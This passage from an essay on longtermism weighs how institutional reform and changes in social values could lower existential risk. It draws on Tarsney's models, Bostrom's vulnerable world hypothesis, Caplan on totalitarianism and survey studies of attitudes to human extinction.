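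One objection is that we know so little about long-term effects that the possible harms and benefits cancel out. Thorstad (2021) argues along these lines in *The scope of longtermism*, concluding that our estimates should stay close to zero where evidence is so thin. The Roman sack of Carthage plainly shaped the modern world, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse, and a Roman could not have said at all. Thorstad allows exceptions, such as the American surveys that have mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. The steps from finding an asteroid to surviving it are few and easy to check. Daniel can strengthen his case in the same way, by choosing reforms that help defenders more than attackers and saying what would count as a sign that they had backfired.

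### Whether the effort makes a difference

A campaigner can work for years on a bill that would have passed anyway, or that never had a chance. Most individual campaigns probably change nothing. Daniel can accept this, because a campaign that fails to affect the outcome nineteen times in twenty still raises the chance of adoption by five percentage points.

The five points are nonetheless hard to establish. Campaigners tend to choose bills that already look promising, so a record of victories may show only that they choose well. A loud campaign can also lose votes by making an issue partisan. And if governments would have signed the treaty ten years later without any campaign, Daniel has bought only ten extra years of an inspectorate.

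### Whether the effect lasts

That last possibility is half of a more general problem. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers attempts to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. Such an attempt has great long-term value only if both the better state would persist once reached and the worse state would have persisted without the attempt. The epistemic challenge is that we may be unable to tell which changes meet both conditions, or how to bring those changes about. Our best efforts might then do little for the far future in expectation, even if it is as important as longtermists say.

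Tarsney models this with "nullifying events", after which it no longer matters whether the attempt succeeded. If the attempt was to save humanity, a later extinction would be a nullifying event, and so would the arrival of another civilisation that would have filled our place. If it was to pass the treaty, the events would include repeal by a later government and adoption by a government that needed no campaign. When these events come at a constant average rate, the chance that the difference survives shrinks by the same proportion each year, just as it would under a discount rate. On a planet whose population neither grows nor shrinks, the expected value of an attempt is approximately

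(change in probability) × (value per year) ÷ (yearly rate of nullifying events).

Making the rate of existential catastrophe ten times higher leaves a tenth of the future's value. The rate matters even more if humanity spreads through space, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of time and most of the value comes late. Cutting the rate to a tenth can then multiply the value by up to ten thousand.

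To find what rate of nullifying events is tolerable, Tarsney compares $1 million spent on preventing existential catastrophe with $1 million spent on public health, which he values at 10,000 years of healthy life. His assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. He supposes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise the chance of surviving them by only one percentage point, so the share of that labour that $1 million buys would raise it by 2 in 10<sup>14</sup>. Preventing catastrophe still beats public health if humanity settles other stars and nullifying events come less than about once in 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, they must come less than once in 83 million years, and it is hard to believe they are that rare. If the $1 million instead raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and a future on Earth has a hundred times as much value, a rate of once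 in about 170 years is low enough.

Nobody knows which of these assumptions is right, and Tarsney shows that this uncertainty favours the longtermist. If we assign a probability of one in a thousand to space settlement, and a further one in a thousand to a rate of no more than one event in a million years, preventing catastrophe comes out 47 times better than public health. He finds this uncomfortable because the case then depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and he leaves open whether it is reasonable to rely on expected value in such cases.

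He suggests that changes to institutions or social values are relatively easy to undo, and relatively easy to achieve later if the first attempt fails. If so, nullifying events would be more frequent for reforms than for efforts against existential risk, which is discouraging for Daniel. He offers this as an intuition, and historical evidence on how long institutions last bears on whether it is correct.

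But an institution's effect can outlast the institution. Suppose the inspectorate prevents an accident in its thirtieth year that would have killed everyone, then closes after forty years. Humanity has still survived because of it, and closing it does not undo that. Daniel needs the inspectorate to last only as long as the danger does, which may not be for ever.

### How much persistence is worth

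A simple model shows what turns on this. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, credits it to Toby Ord, Thorstad and Tom Adamczewski, and Sittler, in *The expected value of the long-term future*, reached the same basic result. Assume that every century carries the same probability *r* of extinction, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on, so the future is worth

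*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r* − *v*.

Now cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave every later century alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. Getting through it brings *v* for the century itself and then a future worth *v*/*r* − *v*, which together make *v*/*r*. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or simply

*fv*.

The value of reducing risk by a given proportion does not depend here on how high the risk was to begin with. A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper gives the example that halving a 20 per cent risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2 per cent risk. The larger risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that if we save humanity this century, it will probably not survive much longer.

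If the cut applies in every century, the risk becomes (1 − *f*)*r* throughout and the future is worth *v*/((1 − *f*)*r*) − *v*. Subtracting the original value gives a gain of

(*v*/*r*) × *f*/(1 − *f*).

Cutting the risk by one tenth in every century gains 5.6 times as much as cutting it by one tenth in this century alone when the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 111 times as much when it is 1 per cent. *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* (2020) suggests that, because treaties break down and most safety measures are temporary, it may be better to build institutions that go on reducing the risk indefinitely. The essay gives this view about a one-in-three chance of being right.

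The factor of 111 belongs to an institution that never stops working. The same model gives the value of a cut that lasts for a limited time:

| Risk per century | Cut of one tenth for 1 century | For 2 centuries | For 10 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.10*v* | 0.18*v* | 0.48*v* | 0.56*v* |
| 1 per cent | 0.10*v* | 0.20*v* | 0.96*v* | 11.1*v* |

At a risk of 1 per cent, an institution that lasts two centuries is worth about twice as much as one that lasts one century. It would have to keep working for about 7,700 years, longer than recorded history, to secure half of the permanent gain. At a risk of 20 per cent, about 350 years would be enough, but the permanent gain is then small. So an advocate who appeals to the large multiple has to show that the institution will last for millennia, not just that its founders intended it to.

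The assumption of constant risk is doubtful. Carl Shulman, replying to the essay, pointed out that it is very pessimistic. With a risk of 50 per cent a century, the chance of surviving a million years is about 1 in 10<sup>3000</sup>, and nobody has grounds to be that certain we won't survive. Many longtermists believe instead that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will become low if we survive. (Clancy uses the phrase more narrowly, for the period of biological danger.) Ord's estimates, as Shulman cites them, are roughly one in six for this century and one in six for all the centuries after it.

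Reducing risk now is worth far more in a time of perils, when risk is high but will later fall. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 20*v*, because people who survive the century can expect about a thousand more. Under constant risk, the same cut was worth 0.1*v*. An institution that started work next century and cut the remaining risk by a tenth for a thousand years would add only 0.8*v*, and it would need about 28,000 years to match this century's cut. If the danger is temporary, then, Daniel should worry more about whether the inspectorate will be ready in time than about whether it will outlive its century.

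Thorstad doubts that there is enough evidence for the hypothesis, since it requires risk to fall very far and stay low. Tarsney calls it plausible but speculative. He points out that settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but perhaps not from engineered pathogens or hostile machines, and that hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined the risks that worry us most today. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* describes another possibility, the "Great Filters Hypothesis", on which humanity will face several periods of unusually high risk. An institution that survived from one such period to the next could be valuable in each, which is perhaps the best argument for durable institutions that doesn't require them to last forever.

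### Rival uses of the money

Even a treaty that satisfies all of this might be a poor use of money. Tarsney cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or $1 billion per hundredth of a point. By that standard, Daniel's treaty looks cheap at $160 million. Tarsney also cites a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which $250 billion of biosecurity spending removes at least 1% of the extinction risk from biotechnology. At the top of their range for that risk, the cost is at most $125 billion per hundredth of a point, but at the bottom it could be more than ten thousand times higher.

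Because the estimates differ so much, Daniel cannot show that his treaty is the best use of $10 million anywhere. He can reasonably reply that nobody else can show this about their project either, and that his treaty only has to beat the best alternatives he knows of. He should still expect that comparison to change as money comes in, because the first $10 million may be enough to win over the governments that were nearly willing, leaving only more reluctant ones to persuade with the next $10 million. Comparing whole types of intervention is harder, especially when people want some of them for their own sake.

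Daniel must also show that the campaign is a permissible means, because a plan can be cheap, effective and durable and still wrong the people it uses.

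## How institutional reform could lower existential risk

Within months of the first atomic bombs, scientists and philosophers were arguing for political change as a means of survival. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that he could picture London's great buildings as heaps of rubble with corpses around them, and that this was a real probability unless the world abolished war. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes his speech: "It is not enough to make war rare." Even a small yearly risk accumulates over time. If all-out nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent.

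In *Atomic War or Peace* (1945), Albert Einstein argued for a world government that would hold the secret of the bomb and control military power. He thought no state would give up its bombs while it feared that others would keep theirs. He admitted that such a government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more.

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured something weaker, international control of atomic energy. According to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), their views carried little weight. The United States did propose such control to the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

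The world has since had neither a world government nor a nuclear war, but this is only weak evidence that Russell and Einstein exaggerated. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity would have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next eighty years. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have been under 2 per cent, so the absence of a nuclear war is evidence against the most alarming estimates.

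The campaign for world government had dangers of its own. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recalls an advocate who wanted to wage war on the Soviet Union, and finds "a perverse logic" in this. Russell argued for some years that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. Someone who is sure that only a world state can prevent nuclear war may be willing to start a nuclear war to create one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, most liberal theorists now think a world state is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving problems such as war, and prefer international bodies with real but limited authority.

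### Why institutions might matter so much

Russell and Einstein's argument concerned one institution and one weapon. Barrett and Schmidt give more general reasons for thinking that institutions have large, broad and lasting effects.

Governments act on a large scale. The United States government planned to spend about $6 trillion in 2022, far more than any philanthropist could, and governments can also pass laws. Institutional reform has broad effects because a government that can make decisions well, provide public goods and restrain corruption will probably cope better with a pandemic, a war scare or a changing climate than one that exists to enrich a small elite. This breadth matters to Daniel because nobody knows which danger will come next.

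Institutions also last. Once a country's courts, parties and tax system depend on one constitution, switching to another is difficult. Barrett and Schmidt cite Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe cycles in which an open economy gives more people political influence, which they use to keep the economy open. In the opposite cycle, a small group that extracts wealth buys influence and uses it to extract more. New technology could strengthen these effects if, for example, surveillance and life extension allowed a dictator to stay in power for centuries.

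The evidence for very long-lasting effects comes mainly from "persistence studies", in which economists use conditions hundreds or thousands of years ago to explain differences between places today. *Longtermist institutional reform report*, by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, mentions several. Regions that had states in antiquity tend to be richer now, and so do migrants whose ancestors came from such regions. Roman roads may still influence incomes.

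Critics doubt many of these results. Neighbouring places resemble each other in almost everything, so a map of some ancient condition can match a map of modern incomes by chance. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced their historical variables with artificial ones that were unrelated to history but varied smoothly from place to place. In most of the studies, the artificial variables often explained the modern outcome better than the real ones.

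Even a sound persistence study would give Daniel only part of what he needs. These studies usually measure income, and higher income need not lower existential risk, since rich countries built the nuclear weapons. The finding about migrants also suggests that what lasts may be the skills and customs people carry with them rather than the formal institutions a parliament can change.

Founders Pledge also cites organisations that have survived for a very long time. Iceland's parliament dates from 930, and the Japanese temple-builder Kongō Gumi operated for more than 1,400 years. But Founders Pledge says that such survival is rare, and estimating how long a new institution will last would require knowing how many others of the same age disappeared. An office that restricts what ministers may do also faces more opposition than a temple-builder.

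Persistence can also make reform harder. If institutions last because they are hard to change, a campaign to create a commissioner's post has to overcome the same inertia that would later protect it.

### Lengthening the horizon of decisions

The commissioner is one of several reforms meant to make governments look further ahead. John and MacAskill (2020), in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, say that elected officials usually look two to five years ahead, and they sort the causes into three groups. Politicians may lack information about the distant future. They may have it but care more about the next election or about people they know. Or they may be informed and well-meaning but unable to act, perhaps because nobody trusts a later government to keep their promises. A commissioner who briefs ministers gives them information, and if she can embarrass them in public she also affects their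 motives, but she doesn't make a later government more likely to keep their promises.

John and MacAskill propose four reforms:

- **Research institutes inside government** would report on long-term trends and on the expected effects of policy. They would choose their own subjects, and parliament might have a duty to reply.
- **Futures assemblies** would consist of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens, serving for about two years on a salary like a legislator's. They would advise the government on behalf of future generations.
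- **Posterity impact statements** would require legislators to assess a bill's long-term effects before passing it. The penalty for a harmful bill might be embarrassment, or an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.
- **A second chamber for future generations** would have to approve every law. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

They think governments could adopt the first three now, and call the evidence for them strong. They describe the second chamber as speculative.

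The pension scheme shows how hard it is to reward people for preventing a rare catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chamber halves the yearly risk of extinction from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance of avoiding extinction for thirty years is then about 97 per cent with the chamber and 94 per cent without it, so the people who set the pensions will almost certainly see no catastrophe either way. If extinction does occur, nobody will be left to reduce the members' pensions. Members would therefore gain more by concentrating on things their successors can measure, such as debts and forests.

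#### Speaking for future people in experiments

All these proposals assume that people whose job is to represent future generations will favour those generations. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and a group of Japanese researchers have tested this assumption in a programme called Future Design. In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Kamijo and colleagues had small groups choose between an option that paid them more and a sustainable option that paid them less but left more for later groups. In some groups, one member was assigned to speak for the later groups. Sixty per cent of participants chose the sustainable option when their group had such a member, compared with 28 per cent when it did not.

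The researchers have also used the method outside the laboratory. In the town of Yahaba, groups of residents drew up plans for 2060, some as present inhabitants and others as people living in that year. The two kinds of group proposed different priorities.

This is encouraging for Ruth and Daniel, but the laboratory result does not transfer directly to their bill. In the experiment, the person who spoke for the future belonged to the group that made the decision, but the commissioner has no vote. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and giving up part of an experimental payment costs less than giving up part of a national budget. The experiment measured how many people chose the sustainable option, and none of the options would have affected existential risk.

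#### The record of real offices

Several countries have set up bodies to represent or study the future. Their powers have differed, and so have their fates.

| Body | What it could do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel: Commissioner for Future Generations | Examine bills, demand information from public bodies, advise parliamentary committees | Started in 2001; parliament appointed no successor in 2006 and later abolished the post |
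| Hungary: Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations | Investigate complaints, join court cases, try to halt environmentally damaging projects | Started in 2008; in 2012 a deputy to the general ombudsman, with weaker powers, replaced the commissioner |
| Finland: Committee for the Future | Study long-term questions and answer the government's reports on the future; it does not normally handle bills | Started in 1993; parliament made it permanent in 2000 |
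| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | Advise and review public bodies and make recommendations, without power to overrule them | Created by a law of 2015; a second commissioner took office in 2023 |

John and MacAskill conclude from Hungary and Israel that bodies with a veto or similarly decisive powers are at present too partisan to survive an election cycle. The four cases fit this conclusion but are too few to establish it, and the Israeli commissioner had no formal veto. In Hungary, the change came when a government with a two-thirds majority rewrote the constitution, and it also weakened other checks on its power. If John and MacAskill are right, this is a problem for Daniel, because the powers that would let a commissioner stop something dangerous would also make a government want to get rid of her.

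The effects of the surviving bodies are hard to establish. The Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport in 2019 after the commissioner had criticised it, but the First Minister also objected to the cost, so the government might have cancelled it anyway. Finnish governments now write a report on the future in each parliamentary term, and the committee responds to it. This routine has lasted, but that does not show that it has changed policy. In 2024 the European Union gave one of its commissioners responsibility for "intergenerational fairness", along with youth, culture and sport, but the role is too recent to provide much evidence.

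Nobody has measured the effect of any of these offices on existential risk. The evidence concerns whether they survived, what powers they had and, occasionally, whether a decision was in their favour. Much of their work has been on the environment and planning, which may matter greatly to future people without affecting the chance of a catastrophe.

#### Whether short horizons are the problem

Governments may not need a longer time horizon to justify doing more about existential risk. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, because a catastrophe would kill so many of the people alive now. If governments neglect even their own citizens' safety, a commissioner who speaks for people in the year 3000 adds an argument that the case for more spending does not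 need. The commissioner might still help by drawing attention to dangers in the next thirty years, but a minister for catastrophic risk could do the same without having to persuade anyone that future generations have a claim on the government.

Looking further ahead can also make a government more dangerous. The Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich, and a ruler who plans for centuries may accept great risks now to secure his victory. Impact statements could also backfire if they delayed vaccines or laboratory safety rules as much as they delayed dangerous projects.

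### Improving collective judgement

A government that cares about the distant future still has to work out what threatens that future. Founders Pledge lists six tasks for institutions dealing with catastrophic risks: foreseeing, understanding, preventing, preparing for, responding to and recovering from them. The first two mostly require better judgement, which helps with the other four only if somebody acts on it.

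The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed how a group can judge better than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. When members are more likely to be wrong than right, enlarging the group makes its majority less likely to be right.

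The assumption that people judge independently is also doubtful for unfamiliar dangers, because they reason from the same past events. John and MacAskill suggest that officials in early 2020 may have assumed that the new coronavirus would behave like SARS and MERS, when they could have forecast its spread from its own properties. Consulting more officials who shared that assumption would have done little to improve the forecast.

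An institution can reduce shared errors by employing people to look for them. From 1972 to 1995 the United States Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies on subjects from health to space technology. John and MacAskill cite a 1990 survey in which 91 per cent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful, and an analysis according to which its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress closed the office despite this record. They also report that Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has made the civil service more receptive to the possibility of unlikely but very harmful events, including global catastrophes. This example is more relevant to existential risk, but civil servants would still have to take effective action to lower the risk.

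Citizens' assemblies, whose members are randomly selected, have also influenced governments. Ireland's assembly, which had 100 members and began in 2016, led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it shaped the country's climate plan. But this influence is little evidence of whether such an assembly would be right about engineered viruses, where the facts are harder and few people have relevant experience.

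Founders Pledge observes that the United Kingdom was supposedly one of the best-prepared countries in the world, yet it coped with the pandemic less well than people had hoped. Expert ratings of a country's institutions can therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform in a catastrophe.

Better knowledge can be dangerous. Bostrom describes the dilemma that the physicist Leo Szilard faced after he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Szilard had to explain why the idea was dangerous to give other physicists much reason to keep quiet about it, but explaining it spread the idea. A public institute for catastrophic risk would face the same problem every time it published. An attacker might, for instance, use the commissioner's report on dangerous laboratories to choose which ones to rob. She could brief ministers in private, but then outsiders who might have found mistakes in her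 reasoning could not check it.

### Enabling people and states to coordinate

People who understand a danger and want to avoid it can still fail because each leaves the sacrifice to others. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand, Peysakhovich and colleagues, 2014) studied this problem with a game about successive generations. As the Harvard Gazette (2014) describes it, five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five; otherwise, every later group got nothing. The players were people doing short online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to Evonomics, and the units were worth money to them.

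When the players decided individually, they almost always exhausted the pool. Most were willing to leave enough, but a minority took far more than their share. In another version, the players voted by each proposing an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. These groups consistently preserved the pool.

Suppose, for example, that three players want 10 units each and two want 20. If they all take what they want, the total is 70 and the pool is gone. If they vote, everyone takes the median proposal of 10, so the total is 50 and the next group gets its turn. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back if others did. But it worked only when it bound everyone. If the two who wanted 20 could ignore the vote and take that much, the total would again be 70.

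Practical Ethics, a blog at the University of Oxford, raises the question of whether voting made people feel more responsible for the future or gave power to those who already felt responsible. If the second explanation is right, voting would help only where most people already care. The players also knew exactly how much they could take before the pool failed, whereas governments do not know how many dangerous experiments the world can survive. A majority that underestimated the danger would vote for too many. The researchers measured whether players preserved a stock of units, which is a fairly distant substitute for existential risk.

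The finding that a vote must bind everyone is still relevant to treaties, because states can usually decline to join them, or join and then cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and went on to build a huge secret weapons programme. The convention had no inspection system, so it may have made other governments less watchful without making them safer.

States have sometimes done better. Bostrom notes that only nine have nuclear weapons, which he credits partly to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. But he gives more weight to the failure to disarm. Both superpowers knew that nuclear weapons threatened them, and eliminating most of them could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of negotiation achieved only limited reductions.

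#### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom uses this failure in a modern version of the case for global governance. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck. He thinks that if anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would have been destroyed, and even strict surveillance and summary executions might not have restored order.

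The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to know that it is true.

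Bostrom argues for stronger institutions by ruling out the alternatives. Governments might suppress a dangerous discovery, but somebody else would probably make it again. They might control the materials, but the materials could be as common as glass. They might threaten terrible punishments, but some people can't be deterred. If only one person in a million was willing and able to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and a police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss 80. Bostrom infers that safety in such a world would require police who could stop almost all of them. It would also require an authority that could make every state comply, because one careless state could shelter the person who kills billions.

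Other dangerous technologies would threaten the world through the actions of governments. If a new weapon let whichever state struck first win safely, every state would have a reason to strike first. Policing citizens would not prevent this and might make it worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. Bostrom therefore treats global governance as a requirement separate from policing.

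He illustrates what near-perfect policing might involve with an imaginary "freedom tag", which everyone would have to wear around their neck and which would contain cameras and microphones. Software would screen the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears could be too late, because treaties can take decades to negotiate and surveillance systems years to build, while a dangerous recipe could spread in days. He suggests that states could build the necessary capacity in advance and leave most of it unused, but concedes that this would give a later government a ready-made means of oppression. He concludes only that the hypothesis is one reason in favour of stronger policing and global governance, and does not say that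 it outweighs the reasons against.

The hypothesis also covers disasters that fall short of existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world's output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. He chooses this threshold because such disasters might justify drastic measures. He also mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, which is the version Daniel would need. It is harder to support, because a technology that could wreck many cities may still be unable to kill everyone or permanently ruin the future.

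The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable even to lesser harms. He has not seen a data series showing that guns, poisons, germs or hacking let small groups do ever more damage, as people claim. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to changing the law because of one extreme case. His request for data is reasonable, but data cannot settle the matter, because a black ball would be a sudden break and the years before it might show no trend.

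### Limiting concentrated power

An authority strong enough to stop all dangerous states would also be strong enough to dominate them. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) centres on this danger. In extracts published in Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Nazis ruled for less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. If totalitarian rule always fails quickly, it hardly threatens humanity's long-term future. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

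Caplan thinks that a totalitarian regime's survival depends on succession, because it lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it. While freer and more successful countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or it will fall behind, and what they learn may stop them believing in it. A world government would have no outside rivals, so its leaders could keep their successors ignorant without falling behind. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession as the main technological one.

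In an extract in Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admits this involves guesswork. He also argues that people who want the world to unite against catastrophes should consider whether unity is the greater threat.

A thousand-year tyranny would be appalling, but by Greaves's definition it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity then had a million free years. Caplan's 5 per cent therefore covers some outcomes that are not existential catastrophes. His historical evidence is also thin for the case that worries him, a totalitarian regime without foreign rivals, because every totalitarian regime so far has had them. The historical cases support the more modest claim that comparison with the outside world makes such regimes harder to sustain.

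The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people who suffer under a national government can sometimes leave, while nobody could leave a world state. Bostrom accepts much of this and warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because the rulers would never allow the experiments that could show people a better way.

He nonetheless argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might make tyranny less likely than a hasty one begun after a disaster. He also thinks that engineers could design the system to work only when several independent parties give permission, and to reveal only what each needs to know. But a determined ruler might remove those safeguards. Heavy surveillance could also embitter people and so add to the few who want to destroy civilisation.

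Dividing power may protect against Caplan's danger, depending on how it is divided. If several bodies must all agree before anyone can use a dangerous power, each of them can prevent its misuse, but the need for agreement causes delay, which could be fatal during a fast pandemic. If each body can use the power alone, the chance that at least one will do so rises with the number of bodies. To illustrate with invented figures, if fifty laboratories each had an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing a recipe for a deadly virus, the chance that at least one would publish it would be about 39 per cent. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse" in cases where everybody means well but some misjudge the danger.

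This leaves room for a position between Bostrom's and Caplan's. Bostrom says that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everybody condemns and to settle disputes between states that could devastate civilisation. An inspectorate for high-risk laboratories needs much less power than a world government. Its most intrusive searches could require the consent of several states, and its member states would remain rivals, which Caplan thinks keeps tyranny fragile. Bostrom might answer that such an inspectorate would fail against a weapon that anyone could make at home. But he too suggests beginning with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and vetting the people who work with them. Daniel can defend these measures without claiming that they would stop every black ball. But he has to ask whether the inspectorate's powers are likely to grow,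 because a body that began with laboratories might later demand access to homes.

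## How changes in social values could lower existential risk

How far an inspectorate's powers grow depends partly on what people will tolerate. If most citizens would be furious about inspections of their homes, a government that carries them out will lose votes at the next election, even if the treaty permits them. Social values also affect which weapons a government is ashamed to use and how much a parliament spends on laboratory safety. People trying to reduce existential risk might therefore try to change what others care about as well as the rules they live under.

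Better values could make an existential catastrophe less likely, and they could make the future better if no catastrophe happens. People who recommend changing social values often conflate these two claims. If a campaign persuaded nearly everyone that the suffering of fish matters, fish may have better lives for centuries, but it is hard to see why nuclear war would become less likely. If the citizens of two nuclear powers stopped hating each other and their values didn't change in any other way, a war that could end humanity's future would become less likely, even if that future were otherwise no better. A campaign against such hatred would therefore help reduce existential risk. The fish campaign would be useful for that purpose only if indifference to fish would otherwise become permanent and destroy most of the future's value, or if someone showed that the campaign affected the risk in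 another way.

### Concern for future people

If voters cared more about people in later centuries, politicians would have more to gain from spending on safety. Officials and scientists who shared this concern might also take precautions that no law required. Unlike a single commissioner, such a change in values could influence every ministry and laboratory at once. But as Shulman and Thornley's argument implies, concern for people alive today already justifies much more spending than governments undertake. Daniel therefore has to explain why extra concern for future people would lead governments to spend more when self-interest has not.

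Anyone trying to change social values to lower existential risk has to know what people think now. Parfit believed that the deaths of the last 1 per cent of humanity would matter more than all the deaths before them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether other people agree. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80 per cent of people dying, and everyone dying. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then judged whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

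The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and put two of the versions to 196 Oxford students. The table gives the percentage who thought the step to extinction made the greater difference.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23 | 19 | 37 |
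| The victims are zebras | 44 | 35 | n/a |
| The victims become unable to have children, but do not die | 47 | 29 | n/a |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50 | 39 | n/a |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect what would come later. The zebra and infertility versions weaken the first tendency, and the reminder weakens the second. (The infertility result could be chance in the American sample.)

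These judgments could affect which safety measures people want. Suppose a government can lower either the chance of a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people by two in a million, or the chance of extinction by one in a million. Someone who goes by expected value should choose the extinction measure only if extinction is more than twice as bad as the smaller catastrophe, so that the step from the smaller catastrophe to extinction is worse than the step from no catastrophe to the smaller one. By this reasoning, about three-quarters of the British participants who gave the usual ranking on the basic version of the question should prefer the measure against the smaller catastrophe.

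The reminder appeared in the questionnaire, so participants answered moments after reading it. The experiment does not show that they would have given the same answer a month later, or that the reminder would have changed how they voted.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. In one survey, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another group of Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent before preventing it should come first. In China, the medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

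The researchers then tried to lower that threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority, hoping the comparison would show how much more is at stake in human extinction. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But when participants had to divide limited resources between extinction risks and issues such as healthcare, those who had seen the comparison gave extinction an average priority of 0.64 on a scale from −3 to 3, against 0.54 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave people a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value reasoning, which did not change their priorities either.

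Daniel therefore cannot assume that people who come to see extinction as worse will want more done about it. A lack of concern may not be the main obstacle. In the first American survey, the median participant guessed that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risks and thought it should spend 11 per cent. Participants gave up nothing by answering this way. But if people already want more spending than they think there is, a campaigner might achieve more by proposing a bill for them to support than by trying to make them care more.

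### Hostility between groups

A war destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon used this point to ask why wars happen anyway. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each side damage worth 20. Each can expect 30 from a war on average (half of 100, minus 20), so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 30.

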